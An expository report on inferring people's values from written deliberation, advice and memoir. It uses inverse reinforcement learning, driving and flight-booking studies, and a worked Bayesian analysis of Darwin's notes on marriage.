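# Learning what people value in life from what they write: deliberation, advice and memoir as evidence

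## Why marriages and careers give so little behaviour to learn from

Value learning is a field of artificial intelligence research on how to work out what people want from evidence about them, so that machines can act accordingly. Most researchers in the field use behaviour as their evidence. Someone who cycles to the office past a bus stop every morning gives some evidence of a preference each day. But people make the decisions that most shape their lives, such as whom to marry or what work to do, only a few times. They do write about these decisions, in diaries, forum posts, letters to advice columns, memoirs and reflections near death. Whether that writing can make up for the missing behaviour depends on what researchers can learn from behaviour when there is plenty of it, as there is in motorway driving.

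### How a machine infers what a driver wants

The usual way to infer what people want from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to how much the agent values each outcome, and a policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

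Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for individual drivers on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁ × speed + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × risk + w₄ × braking forced on others

Discomfort here covers acceleration and jerk, and risk rises as the gap in seconds to the next car shrinks. An impatient driver puts a large weight on speed, and a nervous driver puts a large negative weight on risk. The machine has to find these weights from demonstrations, which are observed actions or sequences of actions, in this case five-second stretches of real driving.

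Nobody drives perfectly, so the method also assumes noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, the probability of a manoeuvre is

P(manoeuvre) = exp(R of that manoeuvre) ÷ sum of exp(R) over all the available manoeuvres

A driver who values two options equally has a 50 percent chance of choosing either one. If overtaking is worth one unit more than staying behind the lorry, the driver overtakes about 73 percent of the time, and if it is worth three units more, about 95 percent of the time.

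To learn the weights, the program starts with random ones, calculates how fast, smoothly and riskily a driver with those weights would drive on average, and compares the results with the real driver's averages. If the real driver went faster, the program raises the weight on speed. It keeps adjusting the weights until the averages match as closely as possible.

The comparison requires manoeuvres the driver did not make, so Huang and colleagues generated about thirty for each scene by varying the target speed and the lane, and simulated each one. The surrounding cars kept to their recorded paths unless the driver cut in on them, in which case they braked according to a standard car-following rule. The researchers took fifty five-second demonstrations from about a minute of one person's driving, using 35 to learn from and 15 to test on. These demonstrations overlap, so they contain far fewer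 than fifty independent decisions. Weights fitted to each driver separately predicted driving better than one set fitted to everybody.

### One wedding against seven thousand lane changes

Researchers can also follow drivers for much longer than a minute. *Driver Behavior During Overtaking Maneuvers from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* counted 326,238 lane changes by 45 drivers, or about 7,250 each. An earlier American study, *A comprehensive examination of naturalistic lane changes*, followed sixteen commuters for twenty days each and observed 8,667 lane changes, or about 27 per person per day.

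Marriage gives little behaviour to learn from because most people marry once or not at all. In survey data from 2008 to 2012, the Census Bureau (2015) found that 52 percent of US residents aged 15 and over had married once, 13 percent twice and 4 percent three or more times. Nearly a third had never married. People change jobs more often, but they presumably choose a career far fewer times than they start a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number of Jobs, Labor Market Experience, Marital Status, and Health* (2025) reports an average of 12.9 jobs between the ages of 18 and 58 for Americans born from 1957 to 1964. They held over 40 percent of those jobs before they turned 25, and 61 percent of the jobs they began between 18 and 24 ended within a year.

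A person who has married once has given a learner only one choice to observe, and the formula above shows how little can be inferred from one choice. Suppose a learner must distinguish between two kinds of driver, one for whom overtaking is worth a unit more than staying put and one for whom it is worth a unit less. The first overtakes 73 times in a hundred, the second 27. One observed overtaking favours the first description by 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, which is too little to be confident. A hundred comparable situations in which the driver overtakes 73 times favour it by about 10²⁰ to 1.

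The obvious remedy is to pool data from many people, as driving researchers do. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed 110,000 vehicles from a drone above German motorways and recorded 5,600 complete lane changes, about one for every twenty vehicles. Vehicles were in view for a median of 13.6 seconds. Pooled records like these can yield an average driver's weights, but they yield an individual's weights only if individuals are much alike. Separate weights for each driver did better even for motorway driving, where one would expect people to differ less than they do about spouses.

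The behaviour is scarce because people rarely make big decisions, not because of how records are kept. In *An investigation of big life decisions*, Camilleri (2023) asked 62 people what makes a decision big and drew ten elements from their answers. These included rarity, lasting consequences, difficulty of reversal and the ruling out of other options. Each makes it harder to infer people's values from their choices.

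Behaviour doesn't show which options a person rejected. This is true of driving too, but five seconds of traffic obey known physics, so a simulator can fill in the manoeuvres a driver rejected. No one can simulate the marriages a person might have had, and often no one knows which were possible, since that depends on who else would have said yes. Decisions to keep the status quo add another difficulty, because they may produce no event to record. When Camilleri had 658 American adults describe their ten biggest past decisions, 18.8 percent of the decisions were of this kind. For marriage the figure was 17.6 percent. Most of these were decisions not to marry, and none would appear in a marriage register.

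The consequences of these choices also take a long time to appear. The job figures above come from a panel of 9,964 people whom researchers first interviewed in 1979 and were still interviewing 43 years later. By the time researchers can tell how a career turned out, the labour market in which the person chose it no longer exists.

People also choose within limits that a record of their actions may omit. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 23 percent of the cohort said at age 58 that their health limited the kind or amount of work they could do. The figure was 50 percent among those who had not finished high school and 11 percent among college graduates. A learner that treated early retirement as a free choice would conclude that many of these people stopped working because they valued leisure.

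More observations would not solve the whole problem, because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. Longer plans also require much more data. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) proved a lower bound on the samples needed to estimate the full set of rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour. The bound grows with the cube of the horizon, the number of steps over which the decision-maker acts, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes the learner can take samples from any situation, which a biographer cannot do.

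### Short records and long plans

A related difficulty is that a learner may have a mistaken model of the person it observes. In a post on this problem, the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans name three things the learner may get wrong: the actions open to the person, the information the person has, and the person's long-term plans. A learner misjudges the actions if it assumes that someone who retired early through ill health could have kept working. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate misjudged information with someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes he knew it was closed will conclude that he wanted a walk.

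Long-term plans matter most for careers. They give the example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100 percent, but any small error in its account of how the tasks lead to the goal may lower its accuracy below 99 percent. The badly wrong model can therefore predict better, and this happens more easily the longer the plan is. Training for a career such as medicine takes years.

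The details of what people do might reveal their goal, since people study for an exam differently from the way they read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they cite a precedent from linguistics. Linguists had good grounds for thinking that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built on that structure predicted the next word worse than models without it. So a more accurate account of the mechanism may not improve prediction. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with human plans.

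They also ran a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the end. After six days of watching her relax, a learner that assumes noisy rationality is very confident that she does not care about the paper. When she finally does the work, its estimate of how much she cares recovers only to about where it began, because under its assumptions the whole sequence can only be noise. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of the wrong answer. The first learner went wrong because of its assumptions about Alice, even though it had the complete record. If the record had stopped on day six, nothing in it would have revealed the mistake.

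Most available records are too short to follow a long-term plan through to its result. Companies and governments hold far more snapshots of many people than continuous histories of a few, and it is hard to work out from snapshots what any individual is doing. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with polling. If a candidate's support rises by two points, perhaps two percent of voters switched to her, or perhaps six percent did while four percent left. Similarly, a thirty-year-old working eighty-hour weeks and another at home with a baby may have different plans, or may be at different stages of the same one. Internet companies do have long histories of single users, but these cover only what happens online. They include the lecture notes a student reads, but mostly not the exam and the internship that follow.

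Rohin Shah, who republished the post in a series on value learning, noted that short records would not be a worry if the learner had a person's entire policy, meaning what he or she would do in every possible situation. He is right, so short records are a practical problem of data, though a severe one for marriages and careers.

### Russell's proposal, and what a page can contain

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already pointed to writing as another source of evidence. In a 2015 essay for Edge, he proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way to align machines with human values. For example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee learns something about how much its owner values coffee, without acquiring the goal of drinking it. Russell conceded that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, but he was hopeful, partly because data about human actions include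 "most of what has been written, filmed, or observed directly". He noted that writing also contains data about our attitudes to those actions. Russell's slides *AI: The Story So Far* also describe vast amounts of evidence about both human behaviour and attitudes towards it.

His analogy was customary international law, which rests on what states habitually do out of a sense of obligation. To identify such a law, one has to know why states kept to the habit as well as what they did, and one can't learn their reasons from a log of ship movements.

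Steinhardt and Evans were more cautious. They agreed that history books and literature are a rich source, but noted that the algorithms take neat pairs of situations and actions as input, and books aren't divided up that way. This objection applies to writing as a source of demonstrations, and is weaker against the other half of Russell's suggestion, the attitudes, since those aren't demonstrations.

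It is therefore worth separating the things that a text can carry. Consider an invented forum post by a woman with a job offer in another city:

"I want to live near my parents. Last year I turned down a post in Denver. My brother took one in Seattle and I think that was selfish. Dad can't drive any more."

The opening sentence reports a preference. It names something she values, but not how much salary she would give up for it. The Denver sentence records an action, so it can serve as a demonstration, although we have only her word for it and she doesn't mention her other options. Her remark about Seattle judges someone else's action. It may express a rule that she also applies to herself, or only irritation with her brother. The sentence about her father gives a reason, which is what behavioural records lack most. From it, the learner can identify which feature of the situation matters,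 whereas Huang and colleagues had to decide that themselves before they could fit any weights.

A stated reason can also keep a learner from misreading long-term plans. If the person with the boring task writes on day three that the exam is in April, the learner has grounds to doubt that he enjoys boredom then, rather than on day 100. It can treat the sentence much as it treats a lane change, as evidence about his weights, because people with some weights are more likely to write it than people with others. More generally, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that different sources of data may carry complementary information about a reward function, and so remove some of the ambiguity that each leaves on its own. But the student may be deceiving himself about his reason, and people who write their reasons down may differ from those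 who don't.

### What it would take to replace behaviour

Calling writing a substitute for behaviour could mean that a text identifies the weights a person gives to different goods, that it predicts what the person will choose, or that it shows what would be good for them. A text that does one of these may not do the others.

To identify the weights a person puts on different goods, we need to know how much of one she would give up for another. The woman in the example plainly values her parents' company, but she could fill a diary with the subject without showing whether she would give up a tenth of her income for it or half. Texts in which someone gives up one good for another are therefore more useful here than texts that praise a single good at length.

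Testing prediction requires held-out choices, which are real decisions that the experimenter hides from the model and then asks it to guess. The model's score means little without a baseline. In Camilleri's data, 82.4 percent of the marriage decisions that people listed were decisions to make a change, usually to marry, so a program that had read nothing would be right that often by always answering "change". A model that has read people's writing has to beat that score, preferably on people who made the less common choice.

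Learning what would be good for a person is a further problem. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, but an assistant that acted on it would keep offering him cigarettes. They think even unlimited data on his choices would not correct the error, so Shah's qualification does not help here. One remedy they mention is to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, advice or a trial period. Big life decisions often involve such thought, and people write some of it down. But Bob could also write out careful reasons for smoking, and a reader would still need a way to decide whether to believe them.

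## Inferring what someone values from what they write

To decide whether to believe Bob's reasons for smoking, a reader needs an account of why people write what they do. Researchers in value learning already explain people's actions with a model called noisy rationality, and some have extended it to language by treating a sentence as another choice a person makes.

### Sentences as choices

The formula for drivers was a special case of a more general one:

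P(choice | reward) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and as before, we divide by a sum over all the options. β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random. When one option is better by one unit, she picks it 55 percent of the time at β = 0.2, 73 percent at β = 1 (as in the driving example) and 95 percent at β = 3.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived this formula for a person who settles for good enough. If all one knows is how far her choices fall short of the best on average, the formula adds the fewest further assumptions, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. They then argued that the formula covers much of what people do around robots, provided the researcher specifies the options the person had and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot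 behaviour. The translation is needed because the reward function only assigns values to behaviour. Switching a robot off instead of leaving it alone, for example, amounts to choosing a robot that stands still over one that carries on, so the robot can infer that its plan was bad.

When a person says something, they choose it over the other things they could have said, and each possible sentence stands for all the behaviour consistent with it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys this instruction, but an owner who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

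How much a sentence reveals about a speaker's values depends on what else the speaker could have said, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot can stand still, walk round a pond or wade through it. An owner who wants it on the far side and dry values these at 0, 2 and −2. An owner who wants it to stay put values them at 2, 0 and −2. "Don't go into the water" leaves standing still and walking round, which are worth 1 on average to either owner. If the owner could otherwise say only "go where you like", worth 0 on average to both, each owner gives the warning with probability 0.73 (at β = 1), and the robot can't tell which owner is speaking. If the owner could also say "stay still", the second owner usually would, so the first owner gives the warning with probability 0.58 and the second with probability 0.24. The warning is then evidence for the first owner, who is more than twice as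 likely to give it.

Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their version is equivalent to a standard model of it, the rational speech acts model. The same reasoning applies to writing. If a man describes a job offer as secure, a reader learns something from his not calling it interesting, but only if he might have used that word. The reader has to guess what else he might have written, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can make the inferred reward worse.

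They also point out that the kind of feedback a person gives is itself a choice. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it by hand or talk to it, which suggests that the situation was urgent. By the same reasoning, if someone writes six diary pages about a job offer and none about buying a car, that is some evidence that the job decision was harder.

However, their treatment of language covers only instructions. The speaker chooses words based on what the robot will do on hearing them, whereas a diarist isn't trying to get anyone to do anything.

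### The flight-booking game

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied requests that also convey the speaker's tastes. Suppose the best flight for a customer is the only JetBlue flight on offer and also the most expensive. If she asks for "the JetBlue flight", a listener learns which flight to book, and can infer that she probably cares about the airline and probably isn't attracted by the high price.

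To collect such sentences, they paired workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had one play a customer and the other a booking assistant. Each customer received eight secret weights, each −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as airline and price. A flight's value was the weighted sum of its features, as in the driving model. In the first round, both players saw three flights, and the customer described the best one. In each later round, they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either book one or ask for another description. Both players earned points for a correct booking, with more if the assistant hadn't asked for another description, and lost points for a wrong one. This gave customers a reason to describe their tastes as well as the flight in front of them. The researchers gathered 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

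Their model of the speaker has two parts:

P(words | reward, flights) = α × P_action(words | reward, flights) + (1 − α) × P_reward(words | reward)

The action part models a customer who cares only about the current booking, so she finds the best flight and chooses words that would lead a listener to pick it. The descriptive part models a customer who reports her tastes regardless of which flights are on offer. The number α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness and fixed at 0.5, sets the balance between the two. To interpret an utterance, the program uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights that would have made those words likely.

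They tested the inferred weights on 1,000 random sets of three unseen flights, counting how often these weights and the true ones picked the same flight. Random guessing would match the true choice a third of the time. The action part alone matched it 52.8 percent of the time, the descriptive part alone 57.8 percent, and both together 59.1 percent. Adding the descriptive part to the action part gained 6.3 points, and the reverse gained 1.3. For comparison, a program that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five scored 60.2 percent.

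The description part helped most when the program had seen few utterances, because customers tended to mention their strongest tastes. The action part caught up later, because customers kept repeating those tastes while each new choice of flight gave information about all eight weights. This is encouraging for decisions that people make only once, where a learner never gets past the first few utterances. But Lin and colleagues suggest that in more complex settings, actions would reveal trade-offs that are hard to state precisely.

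The game is very different from choosing a career or a spouse. Lin and colleagues assigned the players' preferences, so they knew the right answers, and the program learned how people express tastes from utterances paired with these known weights. The players had an incentive to be understood, and the test set consisted of the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the pairs had communicated best. All the options were on the screen, and the value of a flight was a sum of eight terms. A person choosing a spouse has no such list of features, and may want things that she would rather not admit to or hasn't noticed.

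Lin and colleagues left people's real preferences to future work, and researchers still use flights as a test case. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests language models on a flight task with four features (departure time, duration, number of stops and price) and a user whose weights on those features are hidden from the model. The 6.3 points are good evidence that description adds information when people are trying to be understood, but they don't show how much it adds in a diary.

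### What a likelihood for writing needs

To apply the same reasoning to diaries and letters, a learner needs an estimate of

P(text | reward, situation, audience)

or how probable it is that someone with these values, in these circumstances and writing for these readers, would produce this text. The probability of any exact sequence of words is minute, but this doesn't matter. What counts is the ratio between the probabilities under different hypotheses about the writer's values.

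The reward term requires a list of the goods that might matter to the writer. Lin and colleagues wrote their own list for flights. For a life decision, much of the list has to come from the text. If it has no entry for "being near Dad now that he can't drive", the learner will attribute that good's influence to some other good.

The writer's situation covers the options she had and what she believed about them. Someone who writes that she is glad to be staying in her home town reveals little about her values if she had no offers elsewhere. The text often provides this information, since people tend to mention the alternatives they are considering and what they expect from each.

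The audience term must cover who the writer expects to read the text and what she wants from them. Lin and colleagues' α is a simple version. It represents how much the customer is trying to get one flight booked and how much she is trying to inform the assistant for later rounds. Real writers also want readers to admire them, forgive them, lend them money or marry them. What a person writes can change depending on who will read it, and this audience effect can make the same sentence strong evidence of her values when written to one reader and weak evidence when written to another.

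The learner also needs a view of what else the person might have written, including nothing at all.

### Darwin's note on marriage

In 1838 Darwin, aged 29, wrote himself a pencilled note on whether to marry, which his editors tentatively date to July. His reasons for marrying were children, a constant companion and friend in old age ("better than a dog anyhow"), a home and music. His reasons against it were the loss of freedom to travel, clever conversation at clubs, money for books and, above all, time. He decided to marry, wrote "Q.E.D." and then considered whether to do it soon or late. His cousin Emma Wedgwood accepted his proposal on 11 November, and they married on 29 January 1839.

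Suppose a learner is considering two hypotheses about Darwin. The first is that he valued companionship more than work. The second is that he valued work more and married out of convention. The learner starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.

Suppose Darwin would marry with probability 0.8 on the first hypothesis and 0.6 on the second. Multiplying each by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.30, so once the learner knows that he married, the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or 0.57. This is only slightly above 0.5, because convention would probably have led him to marry even if the second hypothesis were true.

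If a man who puts companionship first has a 0.5 probability of writing a private note in its favour, and a man who puts work first has a 0.1 probability, the note raises the probability that Darwin put companionship first to 0.87. If he had written the same note for his fiancée to read, the probability for a man who puts work first would be much higher, say 0.4, because such a man would still have had a reason to praise companionship to her.

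| What the learner knows | Probability of the latest evidence if companionship outweighs work | Probability if work outweighs companionship | Resulting probability that companionship outweighs work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| He married | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| He married and wrote the note privately | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| He married and wrote the note for his fiancée | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

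The last two rows describe the same words and the same wedding, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.63 comes entirely from who Darwin expected to read the words.

The historical evidence supports reading Darwin's *Notes on marriage* as a private note. The editors conclude from its ending that he had no particular woman in mind. The Darwin Correspondence Project once catalogued it as a letter from Darwin to himself, then cancelled the entry because it was not a letter. Nora Barlow first published the note in 1958, 120 years after he wrote it.

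Darwin also wrote about the marriage for a reader. In *To C. T. Whitley*, a letter of 23 November, he told a friend that he was going to be married and called it his best chance of happiness. Almost any newly engaged man would write much the same. If the probability of such a letter is 0.9 when the learner's hypothesis is true and 0.85 when it is false, the letter would raise the learner's estimate only from 0.57 to 0.59.

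A private note may still not be serious. Herter's handwritten copy (1904), in *Darwin's marriage notes, partial copy from Henrietta Litchfield*, includes the remark that Darwin had "perhaps hardly written in earnest", which apparently came from Litchfield, his daughter. She was born after the wedding, so she can't have seen him write the note, but the line about the dog gives her view some support. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the note was a joke and that, if joking, he would have favoured companionship with probability 0.3 whatever he valued. The estimate then falls from 0.87 to 0.79.

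The estimate also depends on which texts survive. Darwin had written an earlier note, some time after 7 April, on the blank pages of a letter from the geologist Leonard Horner. It is almost entirely about where he could live and what science he could do there. It mentions children only as an expense and doesn't mention a wife's company. If a man who puts companionship first would write such a note with probability 0.2, and a man who puts work first with probability 0.5, then adding it to the July note lowers the estimate to 0.73.

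Even this treats the two notes as independent given his values. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply the probabilities of different signals together. But two notes that one man wrote within months of each other about the same decision share his mood and current worries, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated notes would.

The two hypotheses are also too crude. Much of what Darwin wrote in favour of marriage concerns old age, which he pictured as friendless and cold. A man might marry to avoid that without caring much for company in the meantime, and a learner that doesn't consider this possibility will mistake his fear for a liking for companionship. A high probability for the first hypothesis also doesn't show how much work he would have given up. The earlier note is more useful here because in it he tried to work out what he would lose by marrying. He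 thought that marriage on limited means would leave him without country life, tours, books or a large zoological collection, and he considered a Cambridge professorship as a way to afford to marry.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from irrationality

These calculations assumed that Darwin tended to do and write what suited his values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a learner can infer little without such an assumption.

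A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Recovering both the reward function and the planner from it is like trying to recover two numbers from their product.

Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function at all. Applied to Darwin, three of the explanations that fit perfectly are these:

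- He wanted nothing, and his planner produced his actions regardless.
- He wanted to do exactly what he did at each moment, and he did it with perfect rationality.
- He wanted to avoid exactly what he did at each moment, and he always picked the worst option by his own standards.

More data would not make it easier to separate a person's goals from their irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, and the problem remains.

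A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a program that generates the person's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three. It also takes only a few lines to reverse the sign of a sensible reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. So simplicity can't distinguish a man who loves company and acts sensibly from one who hates company and acts perversely.

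A realistic description, by contrast, is probably long because it has to include the size of each bias. For example, they mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker. They call it a conjecture and support it mainly with qualitative reasons, and the results about simplicity depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, but nobody has precisely defined "reasonable".

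People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No one can derive these beliefs from observation alone. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong because it leaves out systematic bias.

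### Whether words supply the missing assumption

A person's own words may not settle what they value. Even if Darwin wrote that he wanted a companion, a learner might still have to guess whether he was a perverse man who hated company.

But writing is also behaviour, and the theorem applies to any policy, including one that covers what Darwin wrote as well as what he did. Suppose a man hated company, but always did the opposite of what he wanted and wrote the opposite too. He would have married and written the same note. This explanation is ridiculous, but it differs from the ordinary one only in having two signs reversed. Readers reject it because they assume that people mostly mean what they write in private.

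That assumption has two parts. One is honesty, or whether the writer reports what he believes about his values. The other is self-knowledge, or whether those beliefs are true. Suppose Darwin is right about which good he values more with probability k, and reports his belief faithfully with probability h. The note then matches his real values with probability

h × k + (1 − h) × (1 − k)

The second term covers the case in which he is wrong about himself and also misreports his belief, so the two errors cancel. If h and k are both 0.9, the note matches his values with probability 0.82, which favours the first hypothesis by about 4.6 to 1. Together with the wedding, this gives 0.86, close to the 0.87 above. If he is just as honest but k is only 0.6, the ratio drops to about 1.4 to 1 and the result to 0.65. Poor self-knowledge would then weaken the evidence nearly as much as writing the note for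 his fiancée would, and at k = 0.5 the note would provide no evidence about his values, however honest he was.

A learner can partly check a writer's honesty by comparing what they write for different readers and by verifying factual claims, such as whether the woman in the earlier example turned down a job in Denver. Writers also have less reason to mislead when nobody else will read the text. But writing privately doesn't make people understand themselves better, and psychologists have long doubted how well people can observe the causes of their own choices.

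Armstrong and Mindermann consider using people's own assessments of their rationality, but reject this as a simple solution. They cite evidence that people's answers about their own values shift with details as trivial as question order, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. In one study they describe, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A learner that relies on a person's self-assessment therefore has to choose between the assessments made before and after the argument.

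Checking whether people later act on what they wrote is a useful test of how well their writing predicts their behaviour, but it can't establish that they knew their own values. If a man writes that he values his family and then works every weekend, he may have misjudged his values or failed to live up to them. We can't tell which from his behaviour alone, because the same actions can result from different combinations of goals and irrationality.

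Inferring values from words therefore requires a further assumption, but a reader who grants it can learn a good deal that actions can't reveal. Suppose that Alice, who put off her paper in the earlier simulation, had written on day four that she was ashamed of the delay. A reader who believed her would have learned from that one sentence both that she cared (information about her reward function) and that she procrastinates (information about her planner).

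Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar example in an appendix to illustrate how to make progress. A different Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls rather than folds. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The two goals are opposites on this hand, but they lead to the same move. An observer who could read the procedure in her head might see which estimate she used, and so which goal she had, if the labels in the procedure meant what they seemed to mean. A diary entry is a partial and unreliable record of that procedure. If Alice writes that Bob is surely bluffing, her call looks like an attempt to win, as long as she is being honest in the diary and isn't fooling herself.

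Written reasons also show how one value depends on another. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value far more than they ever get to demonstrate. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would much rather not have one. He proposes that a learner can infer such values from other values, since people want many things for the sake of something else. His example is Miriam, who wants a vaccination because she doesn't want flu. The value of the vaccination to her, apart from any value it has in itself, is

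(expected value of her health if vaccinated) − (expected value of her health if not vaccinated)

To use invented numbers again, if flu is worth −10 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 percent to 10 percent, the vaccination is worth −1 − (−3) = 2. If she believes she is immune anyway, the vaccination is worth nothing to her. An ordinary utility function assigns a value to the vaccination and to flu, but doesn't record that she wants the vaccination because she wants to avoid flu.

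Darwin's note contains several such links. He wanted a wife partly as a friend in old age, and he believed that home, music and conversation were good for his health. A learner that has these reasons can predict, for example, that he would also have valued having old friends nearby, which it could not infer from the wedding alone. It can also identify which of his wishes rested on factual beliefs and might have changed if he had learned that those beliefs were false. The strongest argument for using written evidence about rare decisions is that the reasons people give apply to many situations they never faced. But those reasons could be rationalisations, in which case the learner will make the same mistake in all those situations.

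### How errors in the model reach the inferred values

No assumption about honesty or rationality will be exactly right, so it matters how large an error the learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works this out for the standard models of behaviour. In its setup, a person's true reward function produces behaviour by one process, while the learner assumes another. The learner then infers a reward function that would have produced the same behaviour under its assumption. The paper calls the learner's model robust to the error if the inferred reward function is still equivalent to the true one.

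They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires the two reward functions to agree on which policies are best, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

Noisy rationality does fairly well by the weaker standard. It identifies the best policies correctly as long as the person has some chance of taking every available action and takes the best actions most often. By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a mistaken value of β. The assumption that people always act optimally is worse, because it isn't robust to any error by either standard.

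The results about time are more troubling for life decisions. Skalse and Abate consider the discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies a reward's value for each year (or other step) she has to wait for it. For a broad class of models, including all the standard ones, any error in the discount factor can make the learner wrong about which policies are best, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same holds for errors about how actions lead to consequences.

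Suppose a woman turns down a medical course that would reduce her happiness by one unit now and make her a doctor in ten years. A learner that assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.95 infers that being a doctor is worth less than 1.7 units to her. If her real factor is 0.8, her refusal is consistent with any value up to 9.3. The learner may infer that she has little interest in medicine when she cares a great deal about it but finds it hard to act for the distant future.

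Behaviour rarely reveals someone's discount factor directly, but writing sometimes gives a hint. Darwin worried about old age at 29, so he gave at least some weight to events decades away. A learner that read this would have reason not to assume he thought only of the next few years. The correction is rough, but the inferred values are more sensitive to the assumed discount factor than to any other assumption.

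The theorems don't measure the size of the damage, since by these standards two reward functions are either equivalent or not. Other work suggests that it can be severe. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hong and colleagues proved in 2023 that when actions vary continuously, as steering does, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This is again a worst case, and typical errors may do less harm.

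Skalse and Abate's results concern policies, and nobody seems to have proved the equivalent for letters and diaries. But the Darwin example suggests that similar distinctions apply. A learner that misjudges how carefully someone writes will be too sure or not sure enough, but it will usually get the order of that person's values right. A mistake about the audience is more serious, because writers with opposite values may be most likely to write the same text. For example, a man courting a woman will probably praise companionship whether or not he values it most.

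Further texts make the error worse. Suppose Darwin had written three notes like the July one, all for his fiancée, and a learner treated them as private. It would count each note as favouring the first hypothesis by 5 to 1, when the right ratio is 1.25 to 1. Its probability that companionship outweighed work would rise from 0.57 to more than 0.99. A learner that accounted for the fiancée as the reader would reach only 0.72. Both figures assume that the notes are independent, so even 0.72 is probably too high.

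Schwarzer and colleagues propose training a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples for which the reward is already known, so that researchers don't have to choose a model of behaviour. The method works even with very poor demonstrations, provided people behave the same way in training and in use. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they trained their descriptive part on utterances paired with assigned weights.

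For diaries and letters, this would require a large collection of texts by people whose real values the researchers already knew. Researchers can tell a player to prefer JetBlue for the length of a game, but they can't assign someone a view of marriage. They could ask the writers what they value, but the answers would just be more text. They could also use the writers' later choices, but these are scarce for the same reasons that researchers turned to writing.

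## Reasoning written down before a choice

In this report, written deliberation means text that someone writes about a decision before making it. Examples include diary entries, letters, lists of pros and cons, and forum posts asking whether to quit a job or leave a husband. The writer can't adjust her account to fit how things turned out, because she doesn't know yet. If the text is dated, a researcher can also compare it with what she did next.

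### What deliberation adds to the bare choice

Consider an invented diary entry by a nurse with a job offer:

"The Bristol job would pay £6,000 more. But I'd be on nights, and Mum hates being alone after dark. I'd go for £10,000 more. Some days I think I only want the job because Priya got one."

If she turns the job down, an employment record would show only that she stayed where she was, whereas the entry shows that she had an offer and that her mother's evenings were a reason against taking it.

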